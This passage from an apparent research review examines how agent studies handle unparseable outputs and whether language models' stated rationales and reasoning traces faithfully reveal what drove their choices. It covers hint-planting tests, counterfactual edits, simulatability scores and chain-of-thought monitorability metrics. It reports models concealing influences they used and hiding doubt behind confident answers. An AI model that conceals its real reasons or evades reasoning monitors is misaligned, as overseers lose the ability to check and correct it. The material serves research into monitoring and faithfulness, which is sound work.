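Suppose agents cooperate in 40% of their readable outputs, 15% of outputs fail, and the default is cooperation, so *d* is 1. The recorded rate is 0.85 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 1 = 49%. If the default were defection, *d* would be 0 and the recorded rate would be 34%. A model with the same 40% cooperation rate and no failed outputs would score 40%, so solely because of formatting, the two models would appear to differ by nine points if the default is cooperation and six if it is defection.

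Counting every failed turn as defection gives a cooperation rate of 34%, and counting every one as cooperation gives 49%. Whatever the agents would have chosen in those turns, the rate across all turns must lie between these limits. If only 1% of turns had failed, the limits would be one point apart, and the choice of default would hardly matter.

A default can also be deliberately pessimistic. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sends models the same risky prompts many times and counts every output not labelled safe and coherent as a safety failure, including gibberish and outputs labelled "unknown". This overstates how often a model does harm, but it is sensible when the goal is an upper limit on the risk. The same rule would mislead in a study of how violent a model is, because a model that writes broken JSON would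 look aggressive.

### Why exclusion and retries can also mislead

Excluding failed outputs gives 40% in the cooperation example, which is right only if failures are unrelated to the choice, and they may often be related. A tense briefing can lead a model to reason longer, and longer outputs are more likely to hit a token cap or time limit. Hirota and colleagues raised the time limit from 60 to 180 seconds for two of their four replacement trials, which suggests that slow answers were part of the problem.

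In a hypothetical example, half of Purple's briefings are calm and half are tense. Purple attacks in 10% of the calm ones and 50% of the tense ones, or 30% overall. If 2% of outputs cannot be parsed in calm briefings and 40% cannot be parsed in tense ones, excluding those outputs underrepresents tense briefings and lowers the recorded attack rate to 25%. In a game with several players, more data is lost if one unreadable action removes the whole round.

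Retrying until an output is readable keeps every briefing in the data, so it would restore the 30%, as long as attacks and other choices fail equally often within each kind of briefing. If they don't, retrying introduces its own bias. Suppose agents choose cooperation 40% of the time but justify it at greater length, so that 30% of cooperative outputs fail and only 5% of the others do. The overall failure rate is again 15%. Cooperative outputs make up 0.28 / 0.85, or 33%, of the outputs that can be parsed, and further retries don't change that figure because each new attempt has the same failure rates. Retrying with an unchanged prompt samples correctly from the model's valid outputs, but those may not represent the decisions it would have reached with more tokens.

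When El Mir and colleagues re-prompt the model, they append a reminder about the schema, so the second answer responds to a slightly different prompt from the first.

Failures cluster in the published poker hands, though not necessarily in difficult cases. One Claude player needed 55 retries to produce a valid fold, even though the decision was easy: it held a three and a five, one of the weakest starting hands. Even if each attempt independently had a 90% chance of failing, 55 failures in a row would happen only about 0.3% of the time. Something about that prompt, or a temporary fault at the provider, must have made nearly every attempt fail. Researchers therefore need to compare failure rates across situations before assuming that missing answers are harmless or that they come from contentious cases.

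### When a lenient parser hides the failure

A parser that accepts almost anything can record no failures even when a token cap is cutting outputs off, as happened in Fan's tests of Haiku. Unfinished text usually contains something that looks like an answer, and such a parser will accept it.

In the scoring task of Hirota and colleagues, the parser takes the first whole number from 1 to 100 in the output as the score. This works if the model follows the prompt's instruction to reply with only a number. If a model instead began "On a scale of 1 to 100, this deserves 72", the parser would record a score of 1. If it began by listing what its neighbours had said ("Judge 12 gave 80") and then hit the cap, the parser would record the other judge's label, 12, as the score.

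The choice of parser can change an agent's action. Suppose a poker agent writes a JSON object with a raise, reconsiders in prose, and ends with a second object containing a fold. The parser that Rong and colleagues used takes the first JSON object when the whole response is not valid JSON, so it would return the raise, while a parser that starts from the end would return the fold. If a length cap cut off the response before the second object, both parsers would return the raise without reporting an error.

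Lenient parsing also saves good data. Claude once wrote out its reasoning before a valid fold, against the instructions, and the poker parser recovered the fold. A strict parser would have discarded that clear decision and triggered a new request, which might have produced a different one. El Mir and colleagues are stricter and never infer an action from keywords in the text. With either approach, the pipeline should check the API's stop reason before parsing.

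### The same request at different providers

Failure rates also depend on which settings the model's provider supports. El Mir and colleagues turned on JSON mode for the models they reached through OpenAI and DeepInfra, but not for Claude, because the Anthropic endpoint they used did not support it. Claude could therefore fail by writing invalid JSON, which JSON mode should largely prevent in the other models, so a higher failure rate for Claude would have been weak evidence about the model itself.

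Ricci reached 15 models through three services and asked for high reasoning effort each time. The services pass that setting on in different ways, and some may ignore it. If reasoning helps a model keep track of the board, part of the difference in illegal actions between models could come from the services. Ray found a similar dependence on serving software, and Li and colleagues also traced the blocked tool calls to the software. None of these studies sends identical tool-call requests for one model to several hosting companies, which would measure the companies' share of the errors.

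### Enforcing the format strictly

Constrained decoding removes several of these problems, so the pipeline needs a fallback rule only for truncation, refusals, server faults and actions that the current state forbids. It also avoids retries for malformed JSON. A strict schema makes models easier to compare because being bad at writing JSON no longer results in more default actions.

The objection to enforcing a schema is that it can turn a visible failure into a valid but wrong action. When Claude returned an object without an action, the poker pipeline detected the failure. If the action field had been required and enforced, Claude would have had to write "fold", "call" or "raise", and the result would have looked like an ordinary decision in the log. Enforcement then works like an unrecorded fallback rule whose default is whichever allowed token happens to be likely at that point. With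 Ray's small models, enforcing the schema nearly doubled the share of outputs that were valid but wrong.

Visible failures also help developers notice when the action list is too short. If Purple keeps asking for mediation, which isn't on the list, its outputs will be rejected repeatedly. A mask would prevent these rejections by making Purple choose a listed action every time.

The handling of unparseable output matters more when a wrong action can do more harm. A poker simulation can retry, but an agent that transfers money should stop when its output makes no sense. A schema can keep some failures visible by including a value such as "none of these", which the pipeline logs separately from a deliberate decision to wait. A model may select this value instead of making a hard choice, so the developer has to count those answers too.

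### What a study should report

Readers can judge the effect of failures on a result if a study gives:

- the share of first attempts that failed, before any retries, for each model and condition and for each type of failure, with server errors counted separately;
- the number of outputs that hit the token cap, taken from the API's stop reason and not from the parser;
- the exact fallback rule, including the number of retries and any change to the prompt between them;
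- the number of recorded actions that came from the fallback rule, and the number of turns, rounds or trials that the researchers excluded;
- the parser's rule for choosing among several possible answers in one output;
- illegal actions as the model requested them, alongside what the pipeline did instead;
- the provider, the format setting and the token cap for each model;
- the main result recalculated with the failed turns set first to one extreme and then to the other.

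## Whether a short stated reason reports why the choice was made

A model can output valid JSON containing a legal action and a sensible reason, but the reason may still be wrong about why the model chose that action. Some researchers argue that stated reasons contain information about how a model decides. Others see them as justifications that would fit the choice equally well whatever had produced it.

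### Reasons from an untuned model

Rivera and colleagues' war game produced some reasons that are hard to take at face value. All the outputs in the table come from GPT-4-Base.

| Text in the reasoning field | Actions |
|---|---|
| The prompt's own instructions for the field, copied out | Wait |
| "N/A" | A targeted attack on White, disarmament at home, and a message asking Green to join forces against White |
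| The opening text of *Star Wars* | A defence agreement and peace negotiations with Blue |
| "I just want to have peace in the world." | A full nuclear attack |

GPT-4-Base is a 2023 model that was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues report its results separately because it doesn't represent the models that companies deploy. Its outputs show that a pipeline will accept almost any string as a rationale, but they provide little evidence about models that have had this training.

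The tuned models wrote far more orderly reasons. After Orange attacked Purple, GPT-4, playing Green, wrote that Green should secure its defences, ally with Blue, trade with Yellow and denounce Orange, and then did all four. GPT-3.5, playing Red, wrote that a nuclear attack would remove the threat from Purple's new weapons, and launched one. These reasons are harder to assess than "N/A" because they read like explanations.

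Alongside the nuclear examples, Rivera and colleagues call a stated reason "likely not an accurate predictor of why a choice was taken" and describe it as token prediction based on what has happened so far. They add that true reasoning would require a provably self-aware model. Elsewhere they rely on the reasons a little more, using them in part to speculate that the agents equate military spending with security.

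Their caution is justified, but the fact that a model produces its reasons by token prediction doesn't show that they are inaccurate. The model produces its actions the same way, and a reason stated before an action can affect it. The model also doesn't need self-awareness to give an accurate reason. For example, "Orange is expanding" is accurate if Orange's expansion helped to produce the choice.

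### Plausible, consistent and faithful

Suppose Purple signs a defence agreement with White and gives Orange's expansion as its reason. The reason is plausible if a reader finds it sensible, consistent if the agreement fits it, and faithful if the expansion helped cause the choice. A reader can judge plausibility and consistency from the output alone, but faithfulness depends on facts outside the output, such as what Purple would have done if Orange had not expanded.

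A rationale can have any of these properties without the others. The stated wish for peace is inconsistent with a nuclear attack. "N/A" makes no claim, so it is better described as empty than as unfaithful. If a model always picked the first action on the list and gave that as its reason, its rationale would be faithful but not plausible. The main concern with a tuned model is a rationale that is plausible and consistent but unfaithful, because nobody can detect the problem by reading it.

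Researchers also call a reason "faithful" in two different senses, either because it influenced the choice or because it correctly names what did. The driving model acted on a planted reason even though that reason was wrong about the road. A reason written after an action can't have influenced that action but may still correctly name its cause. Each of the main tests measures only part of what "faithful" covers.

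### Planting a hint

Some experimenters create a cause that they know about and check whether the model mentions it.

1. They take a multiple-choice question with a known answer.
2. They add a hint towards a wrong option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. They keep the responses in which the model chose that option.
4. They check whether the model's text mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing features in a prompt could sway models' answers without being mentioned in their written reasoning. In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 also often failed to mention hints they had used, with disclosure rates as low as 25%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) summarises both results and extends the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint.

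In 10,506 responses, the model gave the wrong answer that the hint had suggested. Young searched the reasoning trace and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint.

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Trace and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answer is the closest thing here to an agent's rationale, and it mentioned the hint in only about a third of cases. The rate depended heavily on the model and the hint. GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned a hint in 819 visible answers. When the hint was a professor's opinion, 58.8% of responses acknowledged it in both the reasoning and the visible answer, but models rarely admitted in their visible answers to following their own earlier answer. An earlier comparison by Chua and Evans found reasoning models substantially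 more faithful than other models. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), however, that comparison used only hints that appeal to a model's tendency to agree with people, the kind that the models Young tested disclosed most readily.

Young's figures are rough for two reasons. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which can turn up by chance in a trace of several thousand tokens. Young also counts every response that gave the hinted wrong answer as influenced by the hint. Some of those models would have given the same answer without the hint, in which case a trace that doesn't mention it is accurate.

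When a rationale is limited to 30 words, an omission is even harder to interpret. Purple's briefing contains dozens of facts, and two short sentences have room for perhaps two. A rationale that omits a minor influence is incomplete, but it may still give the main reason. A fairer test would require the model to give its single most important reason, and would plant a hint strong enough to be that reason in most runs. Even then, the test would show only whether the model discloses planted hints, while the influences that matter in a war game are unplanted ones, such as a broad tendency to retaliate.

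### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Another test changes the stated reasoning but not the question. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it, then checked whether the models still gave the same answers. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model didn't need the missing part. If it stays the same after an inserted mistake, the content of that step may not have mattered. Paraphrasing tests whether the exact wording carried information beyond its meaning. Young recounts that models could reach correct answers even when their stated reasoning had been disrupted.

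*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applied a similar test to an agent built on GPT-4o. The software reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step and let the agent continue from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then judged how similar the new answer was to the original. By this measure, the answer stayed the same for 92% of general-knowledge questions and 96% of science questions, but only 20% of mathematics questions. In one case, the agent had to start from the claim that humans do not cause climate change and still reached almost the same answer.

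Khanzadeh concludes that much of the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, which comes from the model's stored knowledge. The contrast between subjects supports part of this, since a model can recall a fact without working it out but usually has to compute a sum. But the agent wrote new versions of all its later steps after the change, and Khanzadeh observed that it often noticed the contradiction and corrected itself. In those cases the agent used its later reasoning to reach the right answer, so the result shows only that the answer didn't depend on that first step.

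The sample size is also unclear. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 queries but reports an overall result of 76.7% from 30 audited traces. The subject percentages can't come from those 30 alone, because a rate of 96% in science requires at least 23 questions and a rate of 92% in general knowledge requires at least 12, for a total of at least 35.

A short rationale makes this test simpler in one way, because the actions follow it directly and the model has no later steps in which to correct a planted error. A developer could replace "Orange is expanding" with "Orange is retreating", leave the briefing unchanged and have the model generate the actions many times. If the actions changed, that would show that the rationale has some effect on them.

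An unchanged action would be harder to interpret, because the briefing still reports Orange's expansion and the model can respond to it directly. The original rationale could then be correct about the cause even though the sentence did not affect the action. With a reasoning model, editing only the visible rationale also leaves the hidden trace in place, and the trace may already contain the decision.

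### Predicting the next choice

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for taking stated reasons seriously. Its four-step test is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

1. A model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
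2. The experimenters pick a similar case from the same dataset, differing in at most two features (for example, the patient's age).
3. Another model, the predictor, guesses how the first model will answer the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each guess was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

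$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Simulatability is how well an observer can predict a model's outputs. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much the model's explanations improve those predictions, as a share of the largest possible improvement. Explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 raised the predictors' accuracy from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 points out of a possible 26.0, so its NSG is about 28%. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37% across 18 models, 7,000 pairs of cases and five predictors.

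This is good evidence that stated reasons contain useful information, but weaker evidence that they reveal what went on inside the model. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The substitutes produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 family, for instance, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Any capable model could therefore supply most of the useful information after seeing the case and the answer. But the models' own explanations still scored 2 to 4 points higher in all five families, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. This difference is the best evidence that a model has some information about its own choices that other models lack.

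Explanations also reduced the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the answer. When the answer had stayed the same, gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. Part of the gain may arise because any argument for the original answer makes a predictor more likely to expect that answer again. Consistent with this, the two strongest predictors, which wrongly predicted changes less often even without explanations, gained only about 5 points from them, while the others gained 11 or 12.

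The results were worst on the choices most like those of a war game. On moral dilemmas about whom a car should hit, the average score was 6.0%, compared with 42.8% on diagnosing diabetes, and some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let the car kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that, with equal numbers, it would follow a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and killed the men. The explanation was plausible and fit the first choice, so only the second case gave reason to doubt it. Each model answered each case once, so chance could explain a single reversal, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma.

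Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The label is a little strong, since the predictors might also have been wrong without the explanation. But these cases matter more than the average gain to someone who reads a single explanation before approving an action.

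The explanations in this study were much longer than 30 words. The Qwen models' explanations averaged 135 words and predicted behaviour better than the same models' reasoning traces, which averaged 722. Brevity can therefore help if it makes the model name the features that mattered, but it is unclear whether explanations of only 30 words would keep this benefit.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tests explanations that are closer to short stated reasons. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions on the same passages. A concise explanation given after the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with 18 to 24 for step-by-step reasoning given before the answer.

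Length and order changed together, so we cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the reason being short. The reasoning may also have helped the predictor by pointing out facts in the passage. When the predictor used one model's reasoning to predict a different model's answers, most of the benefit remained (18.2 points instead of 24.0 for Llama's reasoning). Quoting just the sentence that most influenced the answer, as measured by removing parts of the passage, improved prediction by 10 to 17 points. This suggests that a rationale field might be more informative if it asked which line of the briefing mattered most instead of asking for a general justification.

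*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, but an explanation can have either property without the other. If Purple retaliates whenever it is attacked and always writes that it is "defending the international order", readers will learn to predict retaliation from the phrase, even though the cause is missing from it. A 30-word rationale can also be accurate about one choice without helping readers predict the next, because it leaves out the conditions under which Purple would have chosen differently.

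### Reasons that agents give during a game

*TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents playing Texas Hold'em poker. Before each action, an agent wrote a brief rationale and a JSON record of its action and the factors behind it. A rule-based program and a second language model compared these claims with the action and with figures from the game, such as the chance of winning and the bet required to stay in the hand. They classified each explanation as faithful, rationalized or uncertain.

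Most explanations counted as faithful before any shared cards appeared. In the three later stages, far more counted as rationalized, with a similar share in each. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents explain themselves less faithfully as decisions become more complex.

However, their audit mostly measures consistency and accuracy. An agent that folds out of a general aversion to risk and then cites the correct odds would pass, while one that miscalculates the odds, acts on its mistake and reports it honestly could fail. The audit also became less reliable later in the hand, where the language models' judgements agreed less with the rules. The later explanations were clearly worse in some respect, but the study can't show that they were less related to the actions.

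A separate experiment in *TriEx* did test what caused the agents' decisions. The agents kept numerical profiles of their opponents, and the researchers changed one trait at a time, such as aggressiveness, then reran the decision. About a quarter of the actions changed, and nearly nine in ten of those changes were in the expected direction. The profiles were part of the agent's input, so the result doesn't validate the rationales, but it shows how a researcher could check one. If an agent writes that it called because its opponent bluffs often, lowering the aggressiveness in that opponent's profile should make it call less.

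A model's stated reason can also contradict its action for causes unrelated to the model's honesty. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) had groups of agents, all running on Llama-3.1-8B, decide whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert. The prompt asked for an answer and then a reason of at most one short sentence. In runs where other agents could read the reasons, 27.2% of actions contradicted their stated reasons.

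The contradictions arose because the software chose the action by a separate random draw, using the model's probabilities for the two options at the point of decision, rather than taking it from the text. For example, if the text supports dismissal and the model gives dismissal a probability of 60% (an invented figure), the draw will pick escalation and contradict the text in 40% of runs. Contradictions are therefore most common when the two probabilities are nearly equal.

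When an action and a reason disagreed, the software discarded the reason and asked the model to write a new one for the sampled action. This happened in 11.0% of the 92,874 decisions, and another 16.2% ended up with no reason. In runs where other agents could not see the reasons, the contradiction rate was 3.3%. Sampling causes the mismatch in both cases, so the gap is not evidence that an audience makes agents less honest.

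Magistrali and Shani describe the replacements as after-the-fact justifications. In a log without that label, each would look like an ordinary rationale and would pass a consistency check. Even the original reasons were written after the answer, so they could not have influenced the actions they explained. They could still affect other agents later. In one scenario, attackers who argued for dismissal raised the honest agents' probability of dismissing the alert by 0.21 when those agents could not see one another's reasons, but did not raise it when they could.

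The same problem can occur in any pipeline that obtains the action and the rationale in separate steps, such as one that picks an action from token probabilities and asks for a reason later, or one that fills in the schema with a second call. Developers can measure the mismatch before repairing it, and should keep the rejected reason in the log.

### Does a good rationale count as an explanation?

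Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers conflate predicting a decision, giving a believable reason for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two well by guessing the choice and then adding a plausible reason. An explanation also has to reflect what produced or shaped the decision. Wang is writing about models that explain human choices, but the argument extends naturally to models that explain their own.

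Wang proposes four requirements, applied here to Purple's defence agreement. The claim must name its target, which is the influence of Orange's expansion. The evidence must rule out weaker explanations, such as a process that sees only the finished action and writes a plausible reason for it. The evidence must also suit the target, so a claim about Orange needs cases in which Orange behaves differently. The conclusion should cover only the situations tested. By this standard, the reasons quoted from the 2024 war game are believable accounts at best, which is roughly what Rivera and colleagues said of them.

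Defenders of stated reasons reply that people are no better at explaining their choices. In a well-known experiment that Wang cites, participants gave convincing reasons for choices they had not made, after the experimenters had secretly switched the outcome. Wang answers that psychologists treat such reports as data that need checking, and that models' reports should be treated the same way. Defenders also argue that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps a user understand or contest a decision. Wang accepts this standard for communication with users, but not for claims about what caused the decision.

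The best reply comes from the results of Mayne and colleagues. An observer who can use a model's reasons to predict its behaviour in new cases has learned something about how it decides, whatever that knowledge is called. Mayne and colleagues also swapped explanations between models, which is close to the comparison with a rival narrator that Wang demands, and the models' own explanations led to better predictions. But the advantage was a few points, averaged over thousands of classifications, and the explanations were several times longer than an agent's rationale. These results justify using a collection of rationales to form hypotheses about a model, but not believing the sentence given for a particular strike.

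Wang's standard is easier to meet for a model than for a person, because a developer can run the same decision again with one fact changed. In an invented example, Purple signs the agreement with White in 70 of 100 runs and usually cites Orange's expansion. When the developer deletes the expansion from the briefing, Purple signs in only 25 runs. When the developer instead deletes the drop in Purple's GDP, which the rationales never mention, Purple still signs in 68. The rationales therefore named a real influence and left out a minor one. If deleting the GDP figure had caused the larger change, the rationales would have been wrong about the main cause, even though they were plausible and consistent.

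This test works with a rationale of any length, as long as it names one factor. The test can miss a real influence when either of two facts would be enough to produce the choice, because deleting only one changes nothing. It also measures a tendency over many runs, so it can't establish why Purple signed the agreement in any single run.

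## What shorter or hidden reasoning leaves for a reader to check

A developer can delete one fact and rerun Purple's decision, but someone who reads the log later has only the text the pipeline kept. A reader who had only the visible answers from Young's test would find no mention of the hint in most of them.

Researchers disagree about how much a reader loses when a reasoning trace is shorter. Some argue that a model pushed to use fewer tokens will drop the steps and remarks that show what influenced it. Others reply that most of a trace is calculation and rechecking, and that the part a reader needs, such as "White asked us for this", fits in one sentence.

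The effect may also depend on how the text became short.

| What shortens the text | What determines which parts are missing |
|---|---|
| Training for brevity | The reward, which typically counts correct answers and length |
| An instruction in the prompt | The model, which may ignore the instruction |
| A token cap | Position, since everything after the cap is missing |
| A provider's summary | A second model, which did not make the decision |
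| Storing only the rationale | The schema and its word limit |

A model trained to reason briefly might keep a remark about White and drop its rechecking, while a cap cuts off the end of the trace regardless of what it contains. Evidence about one kind of shortening therefore may not apply to another.

### Scoring what a monitor can detect

*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) proposes a way to score how well a model's reasoning trace discloses what influenced its answer. The model answers the same question many times, with and without a cue such as a remark that most colleagues favour option A. Another language model, the monitor, reads only the trace and judges whether the cue influenced the answer.

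Some models would have chosen A anyway, and the score allows for this. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of runs in which the model gives the cued answer when the cue is present, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share when it is absent. The cue then caused at least this fraction of the cued answers:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

Let *h* be the share of those cued answers that the monitor flags. Let *n*<sub>0</sub> be the share of runs without the cue that it correctly leaves unflagged, and *n*<sub>1</sub> the same share for runs in which the model saw the cue but chose another answer. The score is

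$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1, \frac{h}{R}\right)\sqrt{n_0\, n_1}$$

In an invented example, a model picks A in 20% of runs without the remark and 80% with it, so *R* is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. If the monitor flags 60% of the cued answers, the first factor is 0.80. If it correctly leaves 95% and 90% of the other runs unflagged, the score is 0.80 × 0.92, or about 0.74. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. The formula measures only whether the monitor flags enough of the cued answers, and nobody can check whether it flagged the right ones, because no single response shows whether the cue caused the answer.

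*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's study among several that found monitors can do substantially better with the reasoning trace than with only the prompt or the output. The OpenAI researchers, among others, warned that training for brevity might remove important reasoning.

### Three ways of rewarding brevity

In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested that warning on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B. They trained each model on 2,223 competition mathematics problems with three methods that all reward correct answers but treat length differently.

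- ThinkPrune cuts off each training response at a fixed length before marking it. A response that already fits has no reason to get shorter.
- L1 puts a target in the prompt, such as "Think for 512 tokens", and penalises responses that are longer or shorter. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the trained models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- The group length penalty compares several responses to the same problem. The shortest correct one earns the largest bonus and the longest the largest penalty, so even short responses face pressure to shrink. Wrong answers never gain from being short.

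Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness on the same seven datasets using normalized simulatability gain, the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues. They treated the trace as the explanation.

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group length penalty | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
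| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained settings, but shorter reasoning traces were not reliably less faithful. The group length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its faithfulness score. With L1, two of the three models had lower faithfulness scores at 3,000 tokens than at 512.

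Changes in faithfulness correlated strongly with changes in answer consistency (0.87) but only weakly with changes in trace length (0.46). Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured consistency by asking each model the same question ten times and counting how often it gave its most common answer.

The clearest case is predicting diabetes from patient records. Before training, Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of runs for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its faithfulness score on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. Because yes and no were about equally likely at prediabetic levels, even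 an honest explanation would not let a reader predict the model's answer for those patients.

Inconsistency accounts for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings, but only about a quarter in two of the Qwen3-4B settings. The traces also misled predictors when a small change in the case changed the model's answer. Even before training, predictors scored 2 to 3 points lower on these cases with the trace than without it, and training lowered their scores by another 3 to 8 points in ten settings. This is a serious weakness for anyone who reads a trace to learn what would have changed the decision.

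### Disclosure mostly survived

Lewis-Lim and colleagues used OpenAI's score to test whether the shorter traces still revealed an influence. In one test, a model helped a user with a decision after seeing the user's views, either in a short profile or in material such as emails and browsing history. In the other, 150 medical exam questions each came with a sentence that favoured a wrong option by citing either colleagues' opinion or the most frequent diagnosis.

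On the first test, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version, although some traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces usually began by summarising the user's profile and related the answer to it. On the medical questions, most trained models lost 0.1 or less, but all three models lost more than 0.2 under L1 with a target of 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B, for example, fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

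The heavily shortened traces failed in two ways. Qwen3-8B often stopped mentioning the cue, and the monitor judged that the model had ignored it in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% before training. Qwen3-4B more often kept the cue but presented it as agreement with its own clinical argument, as in "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A 30-word rationale could easily have the same fault, since it has room for a conclusion and one supporting fact but not for the order in which the model reached them.

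Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on how far training compresses a trace relative to the original model, not on its absolute length. Across all settings, the correlation between compression and loss was 0.68. They also point out that Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 while Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with shorter traces, but that comparison also changes the model and the training method. Within one model, relative and absolute length rise and fall together, so the three L1 targets cannot separate their effects either. The conclusion is plausible, since a 500-token limit removes more from a model that normally writes 3,000 tokens than from one that normally writes 800, but the evidence comes from only three small models.

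The results for faithfulness and monitorability are compatible because the two tests measure different things. In an invented example, Purple signs a defence agreement in 95% of runs when Orange expands, and training for brevity lowers this to 65%. If Purple still writes "Orange is expanding, so we need White" whenever it signs, a monitor can detect Orange's influence as easily as before. But a reader who knows Purple's tendencies perfectly can now predict its choice only 65% of the time, because prediction requires the model to respond to an influence the same way each time, as well as to name it.

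A model with a good disclosure score is also not necessarily harder to sway. The group length penalty raised the effect of the "most frequent diagnosis" cue on Olmo3-7B from 25 to 39 percentage points. Training had little effect on how much the models followed users' views.

Earlier findings on length penalties were mixed. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, MacDermott and colleagues found that a word-count penalty had no consistent effect on monitorability, while Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty reduced it in toy tasks. None of this work covers long agent tasks. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark of agents with hidden side tasks, but even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete it reliably enough to test. The traces they did study were also much longer than a short rationale, since Qwen3-8B still used about 350 tokens under the group length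 penalty, roughly nine times what a 30-word rationale requires.

### Whether the steps are still there

A reader may want to follow the whole argument, not just learn about one influence. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate a trace for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output).

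Anwar and colleagues used these ratings, on a scale from 0 to 4, to study brevity training in GPT-OSS-120B. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, but only from 3.96 to 3.87 on the easier MMLU-Pro. The average GPQA trace shrank from 71 sentences to 24, so most of the missing text had added little to the argument.

In another test that supports this, Anwar and colleagues looked for passages that changed the probability of the final answer by at least ten percentage points. They found such passages in 41.9% of the traces before compression and 37.4% afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. More than half of the full-length traces had no single passage with this large an effect.

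They then trained the compressed model to put more information about its output back into the trace. A trace earns a reward if it makes its output more probable than the average trace for the same prompt does. If Purple's trace gives "sign with White" a probability of 0.8 and the average over all the sampled traces is 0.4, the reward is the logarithm of 2, divided by the length of the output. On GPQA Diamond, this training recovered 56% of the lost score and kept 80% of the token savings. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it recovered only 24% of the lost score. Rewarding length alone was competitive in this experiment, so part of the recovery may come from letting the model write more.

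A trace can score high on coverage and still omit what caused the model's answer. Suppose a model chose osteosarcoma because of colleagues' opinion, but its trace contained only a complete clinical argument for that answer. The trace could score 4 without mentioning the colleagues. The ratings are better suited to checking whether a calculation is complete than to finding out why an agent preferred one ally to another.

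### Asking for brevity in the prompt

Most developers cannot retrain a model, so they ask it to be brief. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, tested this on open-weight reasoning models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, comparing each final explanation with the trace before it. They looked for three faults:

- the trace reaches one answer and the response gives another;
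- the answers match, but the explanation is inconsistent with the trace, e.g., because it leaves out an admission of doubt;
- neither text mentions a cue that changed the answer.

In one example of the second fault, a model worked out a result that was not among the options and wrote in its trace that this might be a typo or its own miscalculation. Its visible response then presented option A as the correct answer based on the information provided. If a pipeline keeps only the final explanation, a reader cannot see that doubt. An agent's confident 30-word rationale could hide similar doubt.

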